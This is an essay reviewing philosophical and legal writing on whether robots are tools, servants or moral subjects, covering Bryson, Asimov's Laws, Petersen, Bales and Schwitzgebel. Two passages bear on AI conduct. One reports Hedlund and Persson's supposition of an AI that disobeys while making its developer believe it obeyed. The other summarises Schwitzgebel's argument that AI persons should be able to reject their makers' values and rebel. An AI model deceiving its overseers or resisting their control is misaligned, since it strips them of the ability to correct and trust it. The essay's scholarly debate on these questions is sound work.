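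The robot in this story followed every instruction and did not malfunction. A care assistant doing the same job might have noticed the wet sheets and mentioned them to a nurse, even if this was not in her job description. Boddington observes that management may not know about such tasks, because staff on lower grades do them. Replacing the assistant with a robot can also lead people to see a failure as a difficulty in operating the equipment, when they would once have seen it as a lack of diligence.

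Boden and colleagues can answer Boddington's complaint that naming a single responsible person may be unrealistic. They allow designers and users to share liability, and they intend their proposed register only as a starting point for an injured person. But this doesn't restore the duty to notice, which may have disappeared with the assistant. Even so, Boddington's remedy is more rules for people. She wants robot makers to test their machines on the wards with the people who will use them, and to respect a hospital's local norms as well as the law. She objects that the Principles are incomplete, which leaves their basic idea intact.

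### Are robots just tools?

In *Robots are not just tools* (2017), the psychologist Tony Prescott, who also directs a company that develops companion robots, criticizes the Principles' description of robots. The first Principle describes robots as "multi-use tools", which few would dispute, but the notes on the second describe them as "just tools". Prescott thinks the drafters have moved from what most robots are now to what robots must be. A companion, for instance, is someone or something with whom a person may have a reciprocal, emotional relationship, and a robot might turn out to be both a tool and a companion.

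Prescott separates what robots are from how people see them. The Principles cover only robots that are tools and that people will see as tools unless a deceptive design misleads them. But people may also become attached to a robot that is plainly a machine. In a well-known 1944 experiment, viewers described simple geometric shapes moving in an animation as living beings, mostly persons. Prescott also worries that engineers might one day build a robot that can suffer while everybody goes on treating it as a tool. Or people might recognise that a robot has significant mental capacities, and then humans and robots would have to find a way to live together.

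The legal commentary *Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics* partly supports him. It finds that the Principles suit present technology better than future technology and lack a clear but flexible definition of a robot.

Bryson never meant the Principles to cover every conceivable robot. She replies that building a robot that suffers may be feasible, but would be as unethical as fitting a car with faulty brakes. And if AI ever did change what it means to be a machine, a maker who told users so would still satisfy the fourth Principle. This position is reasonable, but it partly corrects the original text. As Prescott points out, the drafters wrote that robots *are* tools and products, and based their advice on that.

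"The Principles of Robotics" could have held humans responsible without claiming that robots are merely tools. A guide dog is a companion with feelings, and more than a tool, yet its owner answers for the damage it does. The rule that humans are the responsible agents would still hold if some robots turned out to be companions, or even able to suffer. It would fail if a robot could answer for its own conduct, but Prescott does not argue that any existing robot can.

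Michael Szollosy, also at Sheffield, focuses on the word "humans" in the phrase "humans, not robots". Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, holds that the drafters relied on an outdated humanism and an inadequate understanding of what it means to be human. He argues that the simple human beings the Principles are meant to serve either never existed or will soon disappear because of new technology. He wants principles that start from a more flexible idea of the human and treat people as "plural and contingent".

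Boddington's hospital gives this some support, since no single, self-contained agent determines what happens on the ward. But the law holds companies, trusts and government departments liable without a theory of human nature, and an injured patient still needs to know whom to approach. The people in the Principles also differ from one another. They include designers who aren't lawyers, vulnerable users and parents who ought to be watching.

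At the Sheffield workshop of 2016, participants voted on fourteen amendments, additions or reflections and adopted nine. They also agreed unanimously on the need to amend the Principles through "a thorough and inclusive process", as Prescott and Szollosy report. Bryson's commentary for the workshop had warned against making the Principles too easy to amend, because a policy document should give steady direction and prevent dithering. When the drafters published the Principles in print the next year, they made only minor editorial corrections.

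### Asimov's Laws with developers as the subject

Hedlund and Persson, researchers at Lund University, revise Asimov's Laws to bind AI developers instead of robots. Their Second Law makes developers responsible for ensuring that an algorithm obeys human orders, unless an order conflicts with the First Law. The law still describes the algorithm as obeying. If only moral agents can obey, developers cannot meet this requirement on Hedlund and Persson's own view, because they deny that present machines are moral agents. If "obey" means "comply", the requirement is an ordinary specification, like requiring brakes to respond to the pedal.

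They test the Laws on a recommender algorithm, the software that chooses what people see on social media. They assume that it gives people very different pictures of the world, and that this damages democracy and so harms humanity. Asimov later added a "Zeroth Law" against harming humanity, which outranks the other three, so the developer must prevent the damage even if users would rather have content chosen to suit them.

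The Second Law is harder to apply because it doesn't specify whose orders count. The algorithm follows the developer's instructions, but it also adapts to its users, and Hedlund and Persson suggest that this adaptation might be a kind of obedience. That is a very loose use of the word, since a user who clicks on an angry video hasn't ordered the algorithm to show more of them. To exclude hackers, Hedlund and Persson borrow Murphy and Woods's idea of roles and limit the law to orders from "authorised" humans, meaning those who use the algorithm as intended. But the developer determines the intended use, so the algorithm obeys users only as far as they want what the developer planned for them.

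Hedlund and Persson conclude that the revised Laws work fairly well in this case. Their test is a thought experiment that assumes the main harm, so it can show that a conscientious developer could apply the Laws consistently, but it gives no evidence that real developers would.

Learning algorithms also raise the problem of a *responsibility gap*, where a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. Responsibility normally requires awareness and control, but a developer cannot predict everything such a system will do. Hedlund and Persson adopt a weaker requirement from other philosophers, which is supervision. A developer who trains, maintains and corrects a system is roughly like the parent of a small child, and can be responsible for harm the system does without controlling its every step.

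Hedlund and Persson then ask whether this would still hold for AI far more capable than people. If the system did not understand what it was doing, the developer's responsibility would be the same in principle but far greater in practice. A system that could act as if it understood would be more dangerous, because it might disobey an order while leading the developer to believe it had obeyed. If the system were conscious and did understand, it would be a moral agent in their view, and Laws addressed to developers would no longer be enough. They consider letting the AI take on some of the responsibility, although each party might then be responsible only for its own part and nobody for the whole. The comparison with parents allows for such a change, since parents stop being responsible for what a child breaks once the child is old enough to take responsibility for it.

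## Bryson's case that robots are owned servants and not moral subjects

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), a book chapter whose title she later regretted, Bryson argues that nobody should build robots to be responsible for their actions. A child grows up to be responsible whether or not its parents planned for it, but she thinks a robot would become responsible only if somebody built it to.

Bryson says she uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own" rather than the usual meaning, people somebody owns. She defines a robot as anything artificial that turns perception into action in the real world, which includes a digital assistant that listens and talks to its user.

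### The argument of 2010

Slightly rearranged, her argument runs:

1. People design, make and own robots. They also set robots' goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots will learn.
2. A robot can be a servant without being a person, and having servants is good as long as it dehumanises nobody.
3. Calling a robot a moral agent is false, and lets people shed responsibility for what they have built or used.
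4. Treating robots as persons costs people time, money and attention that they could have given to one another.
5. Builders must therefore make robots to which their owners owe nothing.

Ownership supports Bryson's case less than the title suggests. Slaveholders owned people who were moral agents, so the fact that somebody owns a robot can't show that it isn't one. Her claim about goals matters more. Bryson holds that people determine a robot's goals, however indirectly, whereas parents decide to have a child but don't choose what the child will want. She grants that an autonomous robot has its own motivational structure and its own way of making decisions, but people chose the motivations and designed the decision-making.

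For the second step, Bryson looks at the history of housework. In a set of British villages between 1574 and 1821, about 30 per cent of households had servants. Cooking and cleaning for even a moderately sized family could take two people twelve hours a day. Bryson says the problem with human servants is that they have goals and interests they deserve to pursue, whereas a robot need not have any. Failing at a task would distress a robot only if somebody programmed it to, and it could just as well be programmed to treat failure as a planning problem.

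The fourth step comes from experience. In the 1990s Bryson worked at MIT on a humanoid robot, an armless torso with four cameras in place of eyes. She told Eric Molinsky, host of the podcast *Imaginary Worlds*, that people who came by said unplugging it would be unethical, even though it didn't work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had recommended erring on the side of caution by granting the rights of agency to anything that seems to act intentionally. Bryson sympathises, but replies that this generosity also does harm. People have limited time for relationships, and a robot is an easier companion than a person because its owner can switch it off and go to bed. She admits that a robot companion may do more good than harm for some isolated people. Her evidence for the harm is indirect, mainly the decline of social life in the age of radio and television, so this step is plausible but not established.

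### Guns, prison guards and a railway station

Bryson applies the ordinary rule for tools to robots. The operator takes the blame for damage and the credit for any benefit, unless the tool malfunctioned because the manufacturer made it badly. When she wrote, the United States was funding research on battlefield robots capable of moral decisions. She sees no technological reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous mobile gun when nobody expects it from a cash machine or a dishwasher, and she argues that being more dangerous doesn't make a tool more moral.

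This rules out one bad reason for calling a weapon an agent. It doesn't answer Wallach and Allen, who based functional morality on a capacity to assess moral considerations, which a dishwasher lacks. But Bryson doesn't object to building that capacity. She told Weng (2016), in *How do we regulate robo-morality?*, that engineers may well build AI to recognise and reason about the ethical consequences of actions, as long as nobody makes the AI the responsible party. She said that turning weapons into "sinks" for guilt would be neither honest nor beneficial.

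Her second comparison is with Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. Bryson writes that blaming a robot would be like dismissing the privates there as "bad apples". Some of them may have been culpable, but ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command that created their environment. The comparison is a little awkward for her, because the privates were moral agents and this did not excuse their commanders. In principle, a robot could also be to blame without reducing its makers' blame. Bryson presumably fears that in practice people stop looking once they have found a culprit.

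The third comparison is with an unstaffed railway station. Its machines may sell tickets in more languages than staff at a small rural station could. But when a train misses its scheduled stop early on a Sunday, nobody is there to apologise, or to order a taxi so that a passenger can catch a flight. According to Bryson, automation lowers a company's responsibility from what a person could reasonably do to what a machine can do, and the company decides how much to spend on the machine.

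Something similar happened in Boddington's imagined hospital, where a duty to notice disappeared along with the care assistant. The station example is a convincing case of lost responsibility, but nobody there believes that the ticket machine is a moral agent. The company shed its responsibility by removing the staff, so correcting the way people talk about machines would not help the passenger get to the airport.

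### Robots to which nobody owes anything

Because robots will always have owners, Bryson turns her objection to owning persons into a specification for builders:

- Builders should back up a robot's memory continuously to another site.
- They should mass-produce its body, so that the owner can easily replace it.
- They should not make it capable of suffering.
- They should avoid a human shape where they can, and give owners access to the robot's program as well as to its sociable surface.

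Bryson says nobody should hesitate to save a human rather than a robot from a burning building. The robot could carry on in a new body, perhaps after some retraining.

A backup protects a robot only from death. If the robot could feel pain, a copy of its memory would not make a fire hurt any less, so Bryson's case depends mostly on the rule against suffering. In 2010 she thought it unlikely that anyone could make a robot suffer, even on purpose. She would allow a robot to report ill-treatment and to avoid its abuser until the owner knew, but she saw no reason to use suffering to produce this behaviour.

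*Patiency Is Not a Virtue* gives the duty a theoretical basis. People can change how they treat whales, but they can't redesign them. With robots, they can change both the ethics and the design, so they have to consider what sort of robot to build as well as what status it deserves. Bryson notes that societies already treat some artefacts, including particular books and flags, as moral patients. They could do the same for robots, but she asks whether AI experts should recommend it and who would benefit.

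Bryson judges the options by whether they keep a moral system coherent and disturb existing norms as little as possible. She thinks making AI a moral subject would benefit people mainly by flattering them that they had created something that matters. She allows that it might also be a simpler way to control very complex intelligence, but objects that it would let sellers and operators easily escape responsibility. She also considers the AI's interests, and calls AI systems "second-order moral patients" because builders should avoid making them long for status or fear injury. She says no AI loses by this unless things that nobody has built have rights.

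Bryson calls her preference for avoiding such machines "still open to debate", but she is confident that people *can* avoid them. That confidence is harder to justify. She says that people can stay agnostic about whether AI has conscious experience, because they can leave suffering out of its motivation, and that no existing AI suffers. But someone who is agnostic about AI experience isn't in a good position to say that no existing AI suffers. If suffering arose unplanned, as Prescott feared it might, people would have to discover it, and by then they could no longer choose whether to create it. Bryson answers that nothing so far suggests that useful intelligence requires pain or social striving. If such evidence appears, she says, people should stop, take advice and legislate before going on. That plan is sensible if the evidence appears before the robots are built.

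Robots come close to meeting Bryson's definition of moral action. It requires a situation with more than one possible action, a society that considers at least one of them more beneficial than the others, and an agent that can recognise which action the society approves of and act on that knowledge. She has no doubt that engineers can build such an agent, but she thinks it would lack freedom, by which she means a capacity for choice that society recognises. Following Dennett, she thinks people credit one another with choice because human behaviour is too complex for any better explanation. A machine would count as free only if its makers hid its workings so thoroughly that society could do nothing except punish it and hope it learned. She does not consider neural networks hidden in this sense, because people understand the principles by which the networks learn.

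### A servant that doesn't obey

Bryson objects to "obey" but recommends thinking of robots as servants or slaves, which is odd because taking orders is most of what servants and slaves do. Her definition of servants as objects subordinate to people's goals and built to improve their lives removes some of the oddity. A kettle is a servant in that sense, although nobody gives it orders. She tends to use "obedient" for fantasies, such as the "super-obedient robot citizens" of the 2010 chapter or the "perfect, obedient, cyber 'children'" that, as she told Weng, people long to construct. Her use of the two words is consistent enough in meaning, since "servant" describes a function and "obedient" describes an imaginary person.

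Bryson's title misled readers more than "obey" is ever likely to. She wanted to stop people from thinking of robots as persons, but the word "slave" brings persons to mind at once. She told Molinsky that she tried a more striking title because two earlier attempts to publish the argument had made little impression. Readers took her to mean that robots could be human and that people should treat them badly. "I regret this now," she said. In a later blog post, she explains that she had assumed no human may be a slave, so she thought she was plainly asserting that robots are not human. She no longer uses the line in talks because she realised that nobody can say "slave" without invoking its human history. In 2021 she added that the metaphor "may now seem insane", though electrical engineers had used it widely.

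She regrets the word but not the argument, so her apology doesn't satisfy critics who think that servitude would wrong the robot itself.

In the 2010 chapter, Bryson also offers another way to think of robots, for readers who would not want a servant in the house. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers had argued that a person's mind can extend to things outside the head, such as a notebook she relies on to remember. Bryson suggests that a robot whose only goals come from its owner is an extension of the owner in the same way. In 2016 she called AI "a sort of mental prosthetic". This comparison fits her objection to "obey" much better than the servant one does, because an order needs one party to give it and another to receive it, and a woman with an artificial hand closes it without giving it an order.

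But the condition about goals is hard to meet. A home assistant may also serve its manufacturer, which might want it to recommend certain shops or collect data. When two people in a household give it conflicting instructions, it can't be a simple extension of both. The idea of a robot as an extension of its user works best for a device with one user and no other interested party, and few commercial robots are like that.

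### Two meanings of "moral agency"

In the 2010 chapter, Bryson says that many researchers want to build AI with moral agency, which she explains as AI "to which we would owe ethical obligations as we do to a person". This describes moral patiency. She also writes that robots under direct remote control do not "deserve" moral agency, as if it were a form of protection. But when she discusses guns and dishwashers, she uses the term in its usual sense of being answerable for what one does.

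The claim that obeying implies moral agency can therefore mean two things. It usually means that a robot that obeys could be to blame for its actions, which raises Bryson's worry about misplaced blame. It can also mean that people would have moral obligations to the robot, and that its owner could wrong it.

In 2016, Bryson's *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* treated agency and patiency as separate questions. She made her remark about obeying the same year, so she probably meant agency in the usual sense, especially as the principle that replaced the Second Law calls humans the *responsible* agents. But she used the past tense because she was explaining what the drafters had intended in September 2010, the year her chapter used the phrase in both senses.

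The patiency reading fits everyday examples better. People owe something to a soldier who follows orders and to a dog that comes when called, but not to a lift that goes to the fourth floor. The dog is an awkward case only for the agency reading. A few examples don't establish a rule, and Bryson never argues for this one. If the rule were true, though, it would bring her close to her critics, because a truly obedient robot would be the kind of thing she forbids builders to make.

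### Language-model agents

Companies now sell language models, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text, as agents that can buy things and operate other software for their users. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a keynote for researchers who build software agents, Bryson (2026) describes experts who can only "gape in horror" as ordinary users hand passwords and credit cards to systems that nobody has validated.

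These agents have changed her account of what the machines are. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) accept that the word "tool" no longer covers them. A tool has a particular purpose and a person who applies it, whereas the new systems are general and can act through other digital services without a human. They also accept that nobody can fully understand how such a model works inside, so they rely on checking what it does. If a system highlights the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read the documents and see whether it has found the right ones. That is reasonable for two documents, but checking ten thousand could take as much effort as doing the work.

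The argument against moral agency has also changed, from one based on freedom in 2016 to one based on punishment. Schmitz and Bryson argue that institutions can hold people responsible because people reliably dislike losing money, status or liberty. Engineers can easily build an AI system that responds to penalties, but an operator or a hacker can just as easily remove the response or wipe the memory of the penalty. This is true whether or not the system is conscious. Floridi and Sanders had proposed modifying or deleting artificial agents that misbehave. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this no more holds the agents responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

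Bryson's 2010 rules for building robots also make them hard to deter. She wanted backups and replaceable bodies so that owners would have no obligations to their robots, and a robot with both has little to lose. Schmitz and Bryson note that humans respond to penalties because of characteristics that many people think make a being a moral patient. Agency and patiency are still distinct, but this gives Bryson a reason, missing from her 2010 chapter, to expect that an agent will also be a patient.

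Their paper also hints at what obedience involves through the sociologist Max Weber's ideal official, who carries out an order "exactly as if the order agreed with their own convictions". Such an official has convictions, sets them aside, and in return bears little blame for decisions made within the rules. A machine cannot make this exchange if it has no convictions to set aside and no blame to avoid.

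Schmitz and Bryson say that people who mistake an AI system for a moral agent may create an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that goes unnoticed because somebody seems to be answerable. They blame these sinks on how the institution and its technology are designed, and think better design can prevent them. They argue that AI should be the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an organisation, which add to what its human members can do but bear none of the responsibility. This applies the older view of the robot as an extension of its owner to a government department.

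In the slides for her 2026 keynote, Bryson draws an AI "friend" as a foundation model derived from human culture, a layer of guardrails that a company designed and trained, some memory specific to the user, and then the user. She calls the arrangement "By no means autonomous". In this diagram, the user supplies very little of what guides the machine, so it is hard to see the machine as mainly an extension of the user.

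The slides also restate the duty of 2010 and explain why robots are not people's peers. Bryson sorts things by two questions:

| | Unique and vulnerable | Not unique, or not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Can know and carry out the law** | Most humans, many corporations | Intelligent legal systems, shell companies |
| **Cannot** | Animals, humans who lack the understanding, badly designed AI | Most artefacts |

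Her example of badly designed AI is a system with no autosave. It ends up beside the animals because its maker forgot the backup.

Bryson's language on personhood has become stronger. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (2026), she answers a correspondent who had read the 2010 chapter and was discussing a technical protocol for recognising AI persons. She calls the chapter early work that she and her colleagues have since developed, partly in a 2017 legal paper with Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. She writes that it is *impossible* to build an artefact that is a human being's peer. She argues that anything a company can manufacture and copy quickly would become "just a vector of power for capital" if given responsibility, and that the largest models are corporate infrastructure. The announcement of her September 2026 Max Planck Law talk, *How and Why Maintain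 Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty*, similarly describes AI systems as expressing capital and existing human culture, "not personality".

"Impossible" is a stronger claim than Bryson made in 2016, when she allowed that engineers might be able to create AI that met current requirements for agency or patiency, but argued that they shouldn't. It is also stronger than the 2025 argument by Schmitz and Bryson, who say only that a system whose motivation nobody could tamper with would probably be unsuitable for a government office, because it would still differ too much from people in power and speed. The stronger claim may follow from what Bryson now means by responsibility, something that peers assign to one another to keep their society going. An artefact that its owner can copy in minutes is not a peer in this sense, however well it reasons. Language-model agents have led Bryson to replace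 the simple comparison with tools with a different argument, but she still holds that the people and companies behind a machine must answer for what it does.

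## The objection from servitude: if a robot can obey, may it be commanded?

Suppose that only a moral subject can obey in the strict sense. Bryson would conclude that people should stop calling robots obedient, because robots are not moral subjects and, as she argued in her 2010 chapter, nobody should build any that are. Other writers consider a robot that really does obey. That robot would then be a moral subject, so it might be wrong to command it, even though calling it obedient would be accurate.

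These conclusions are compatible, since one is about the robots that companies sell now and the other is about robots they might sell later. But the second needs a further step, because people often give orders to moral subjects without wronging them. A head chef tells a cook to chop onions, for example, and a shepherd whistles to a dog. The cook, however, can quit and has a life outside the kitchen. The objection is to servitude, in which a being exists to carry out someone else's wishes.

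### Aristotle's living tool

The idea of a machine that does a slave's work is much older than robots. In the first book of the *Politics* (1253b), Aristotle divides a household's tools into lifeless and living ones. A ship's pilot, for example, uses a lifeless rudder and a living lookout. Aristotle calls a slave a living possession and a tool that ranks above the other tools. He then imagines tools that could do their own work, either on command or by seeing what was needed, like the statues of Daedalus or the self-moving tripods of Hephaestus. If shuttles wove and plectrums played the lyre by themselves, he says, craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves.

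Benjamin Jowett's Victorian translation of Aristotle's *Politics* describes tools "obeying or anticipating the will of others". The Greek participle means only "having been ordered", so Jowett added the idea of obeying.

Aristotle's explanation of why households needed slaves also suggests how they might do without them. He wrongly held that some people are slaves by nature, able to follow reasoning but not to deliberate for themselves. A machine that could do everything a slave did, from weaving to minding the children, might have to resemble the slave so closely that calling it a tool would repeat his mistake.

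### Andrew and the order to dismantle himself

In Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man," a household robot named Andrew wins the right to keep what he earns from his wood carvings, with help from the family's youngest daughter, and then goes to court for his freedom. The opposing lawyer argues that only a human being can be free. The judge rules that nobody has the right to deny freedom to an object whose mind can grasp the idea and want it.

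The ruling doesn't change Andrew's brain, which still contains the Three Laws. Soon afterwards he is on his way to the library, wearing clothes to look more like a man, when some bullies order him to undress and then to take himself apart. The Second Law requires him to obey, and he can't fight back without risking a breach of the First. Little Miss's son arrives just in time to save him.

Andrew is legally free at this point, but any passer-by can still order him to destroy himself. Murphy and Woods's version of the Second Law, under which a robot responds to people according to their roles, would have protected him from strangers, but perhaps not from an owner who gave the same order.

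Anderson argues from this story that the Three Laws are wrong for robots whether or not robots have moral standing (her term for being a moral patient). She begins with robots like Andrew, applying several philosophers' tests for moral standing to him. Jeremy Bentham asked whether a being can suffer, and Andrew quivers when he realises that he cannot protect himself. Kant required self-consciousness, and when a robot surgeon refuses to perform a damaging operation on Andrew, Andrew replies that the rule protects human beings and that he too is a robot. Michael Tooley held that a being can have a right only to something it can want, and Andrew tells the court that he wants to be free. Since Andrew passes most or all of the tests, Anderson concludes that Laws that make him a slave are immoral.

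Tibor Machan's test comes closest to Bryson's remark about obeying, because Machan gives rights only to moral agents. If he were right, teaching a machine to respect other people's rights might be enough to give it rights. Anderson objects that young children have rights although nobody can expect them to behave morally, so a being can have rights without being responsible for what it does. Anderson also argues that a machine may follow moral principles only because it was programmed to, whereas a responsible agent has to intend the act and, in some sense, be able to do otherwise.

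She credits Andrew with both because he finds inventive ways of keeping the Laws. Late in life, he arranges for his brain to run down so that people will accept him as human. He argues that this doesn't break the Third Law, since his aspirations matter more to his life than his body does.

People rarely find evidence of agency in how somebody keeps a rule. The robot circling the pool on Mercury shows no sign of having considered what the Third Law is for, while Andrew interprets the law in a way that suits him. But Asimov can tell his readers what goes on inside Andrew, and Anderson admits that this would be hard to establish for a real robot. In the story, Little Miss tells her father that she doesn't know what he or Andrew feels inside and can only go by their reactions. Her answer is more convincing for her father, who has the same kind of brain as she does, than for a machine whose makers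 may have copied only the reactions.

### Kant's dog and the robot without moral standing

Anderson then supposes that robots have no moral standing and argues that even so, people should not give them the Three Laws. Kant thought that animals exist for human ends and that people owe them nothing directly. But he condemned cruelty to animals because it hardens a person towards other people. He also thought that an owner should keep a faithful old dog until it dies, since this supports the owner in his duties to human beings.

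In Asimov's story, the bullies go straight from tormenting Andrew to insulting the man who rescues him. Anderson infers that Laws that let people mistreat robots make people more likely to mistreat one another, especially if the robots look or act human.

This argument is weaker than the one about Andrew. Bullies who mistreat a robot and then a man may have been unpleasant to begin with. Anderson needs evidence that mistreating robots makes people worse, and she gives none from outside the story. Manufacturers could also avoid much of the problem by making robots less like people, as Bryson recommends.

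Because Kant let people use animals for their own purposes, Anderson accepts that people may force machines without moral standing to serve them, as long as they don't mistreat the machines. For such machines, her only complaint about the Second Law is that it has no limits. If engineers amended the Law so that a robot refused orders to damage or degrade itself for somebody's amusement, Kant would have little to object to. Her argument is therefore a reason to reject Asimov's wording, as she intends, but not a reason to stop giving robots orders.

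### Servants who want to serve

A robot with moral standing might still enjoy its work. In 2006 the philosopher Mark Walker argued against building robots to do all the jobs people dislike, because some of those jobs need human-level intelligence and machines with that intelligence would have to count as people's moral equals. It would then be wrong, other things being equal, to own them or design them expressly for human labour.

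In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Steve Petersen (2007) agrees with Walker that robots could be persons, that nobody may own a person, and that slavery is wrong for any person, whatever it is made of. But he says that slaves work against their will, whereas engineers could design a robot from scratch to want its work. He imagines one that finds the look and smell of fresh laundry as rewarding as humans find an orgasm. He distinguishes designing a robot from scratch from brainwashing, which replaces the desires of an existing person.

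Petersen compares robot servants to retrievers. People bred these dogs to fetch, the dogs love it, and it would be unkind to stop them. A much cleverer retriever that still loved fetching would fetch more resourcefully. Petersen takes intelligence to be something like adaptability in pursuit of goals, which leaves open what the goals are. A robot need not find a life of laundry dull, even though most people would.

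Critics reply that the same reasoning would permit companies to engineer human servants, like the Deltas in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen takes this objection seriously, but he argues that each of the main ethical theories either fails to explain what is wrong with engineering human servants or gives a reason that doesn't apply to robots. An Aristotelian can say that humans have a natural way to flourish and that the Deltas' makers have diverted them from it, but robots have no such nature apart from their design. A Kantian who objects to a laundry robot faces a dilemma: if the robot is autonomous, letting it wash clothes respects its own ends, and if it is not, using it wrongs it no more than using a washing machine wrongs the machine.

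A utilitarian may object that the robot's life is poorer than one with friendship and philosophy in it. But a robot with different desires would have been a different robot, so this one was not deprived of a better life. Its makers are choosing between creating a robot that is content doing laundry and creating nobody. Petersen finds it hard to call creating the robot wrong, because by the same standard every dolphin's birth would make the world slightly worse.

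He admits that this answer brings in a notorious puzzle in population ethics, which Derek Parfit made famous. Some illustrative numbers show how it works:

1. Ten people have lives worth 10 units each.
2. Ten more people come into existence with lives worth 2 units each, and nobody is worse off. The total is now 120.
3. Everyone moves to 7 units. The total rises to 140 and the inequality disappears.

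If neither change makes things worse, then a population of twenty people at 7 is at least as good as one of ten people at 10. Repeating the changes leads to the conclusion that an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living is at least as good too. Parfit called this conclusion "repugnant", and Petersen says that he, like Parfit, can't solve the puzzle. He can't consider his defence of robot servants complete until somebody does.

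Petersen's later chapter, *Designing People to Serve*, approaches the matter more gradually. He imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that makes people to order out of flesh or metal. One button makes an ordinary person. Others make a person who has an unusual love of mathematics, one who loves helping everybody, and one who loves looking after two particular children, Jack and Jill. The last is Walker's example, a robot nanny called the Mary Poppins 3000, which hurries from the assembly line to the children's house and begs to take care of them.

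Petersen argues that natural selection might one day produce people who intensely love mathematics or helping others, and that nobody would think them less free. The Person-o-Matic could make an exact copy of one of these people, and he doesn't see how the copy could be less free. Walker says the nanny's makers have robbed it of a life plan "of its own choosing". Petersen replies that a nanny, a sculptor and a launderer with equally strong desires are equally free.

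Petersen's conditions for making robot servants would not suit a manufacturer. He argues that if a robot reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, as Gandhi reasoned his way out of eating, forcing it to continue would be slavery. If people stopped wearing clothes, they would have to dirty clothes for the robots to wash. A family might pay for a robot's creation, much as it pays an obstetrician, but it would not own the robot. Petersen and Bryson therefore agree that nobody may own a robot that is a person, but they disagree about whether anyone should make one.

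The laundry robot also doesn't obey anybody in the strict sense. It washes clothes because it loves washing them, and it would do so even if the family forgot to ask. Petersen's best example therefore supports the case for willing service but doesn't address orders.

### Autonomy

*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) concentrates on an AI that wants to serve people as such, and that therefore treats what somebody wants as a reason to act. For example, it vacuums because its user would like a clean floor. This is very close to obeying in the strict sense.

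Bales imagines a case as favourable to servitude as he can make it. In it, the AI has moral status and is roughly as sophisticated as a human being. It is happy in its work, free to leave, and never has to do anything immoral. It has wanted to serve since it came into existence, and it wants nothing else.

Bales argues that making such an AI would still impair its autonomy, or ability to govern itself, because it would always have to check what somebody else wants before it knew what to aim at. He compares it with the "deferential wife", a character invented by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. The wife seems to lack self-respect, but even she would have some wishes of her own, and the AI has none.

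This argument does not apply to Petersen's launderer, which wants clean laundry for its own sake. For that case, Bales considers how the servant came to exist, using an example from Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student and Beth is not, until the dean hypnotises Beth to give her a psychology like Ann's. The two women are now much the same, yet only Ann seems autonomous, so autonomy must depend partly on a person's history. According to Bales, the makers of a willing servant give it desires it cannot in practice shed, and they choose those desires to suit themselves.

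Petersen would say that an exact copy of a free person must be free, but Bales would say that this depends on why somebody made the copy. Bales acknowledges assuming a disputed kind of theory, on which a person's history and relations with others affect autonomy. Beth is also an imperfect comparison, because the dean overwrote desires she already had, the kind of change Petersen excluded.

Bales has the stronger argument about dogs. A labrador has many desires that don't benefit its owner, and it often wants to keep fetching after the owner has had enough. Bales also rejects the idea that an act can be wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table may do her no harm and still act wrongly. A couple who had a child in order to sell it into slavery would act wrongly even if the child preferred that life to none.

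Bales's conclusion is more modest than the title suggests. He claims that there is a strong reason against creating willing servants, but that other reasons could outweigh it, and he worries that he may be projecting human needs onto machines. He also allows that an AI could be made to serve people to some extent without impairing its autonomy, if it had a wider range of desires and could give some of them up. Giving orders to such an AI might be no worse than giving orders to a cook.

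### Self-respect and the right to rebel

Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, objects more strongly to creating happy servants. His example is Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who devotes herself to a girl named Josie and ends up in a junkyard, perfectly satisfied. Schwitzgebel calls her creation an atrocity, though a beautiful one, because her makers gave her the intelligence to see that she matters as much as Josie but not the emotional capacity to value herself accordingly. In the earlier *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, he and Mara Garza feared that people would be tempted to build AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for its creators.

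Schwitzgebel calls an AI system "safe" if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and "aligned" if its goals match human goals. His argument, in outline, is:

1. An AI that is both safe and aligned is unable to throw off the values its makers gave it, or to rise up when people oppress it.
2. If an AI matters morally as much as a human being does, it ought to be able to do both.
3. So nobody should make an AI of that kind safe and aligned.

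Petersen compared robot servants to employees. In reply, Schwitzgebel describes a man named Cam, who has cleared up in his university's cafeteria since graduating there in the 1980s. Cam enjoys the work, talks about ideas with professors, and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. He follows his employer's reasonable requests, and Schwitzgebel sees no lack of self-respect in that. A robot could choose the same life, but it would quit if conditions became bad, and it would not hand over its motorcycle just because a human wanted it. Schwitzgebel therefore thinks that someone can take orders and keep their self-respect if they are able to stop.

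The argument depends on what "safe" means in the first premise. Patients can rely completely on a good surgeon not to harm them for her own gain, and she doesn't lack self-respect. Schwitzgebel means a stronger kind of safety, which would require an AI person to give up its life to save a child's hand. Nobody should demand that of a person, so his argument works against unlimited deference, but it doesn't rule out an AI person that is reliably decent.

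Makers can also satisfy Schwitzgebel by never building AI persons, which is Bryson's policy. But they may not know whether they have built an AI person. Schwitzgebel thinks even a century is an optimistic estimate for settling what gives a being moral standing and how to detect it in a machine. Until then, he would let people design AI to be safe and aligned only if they know it lacks humanlike standing. In his view, a company that couldn't tell should not build the system. He makes an exception for emergencies, such as when only a safe and aligned superintelligence could save humanity.

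### Masters and hidden workers

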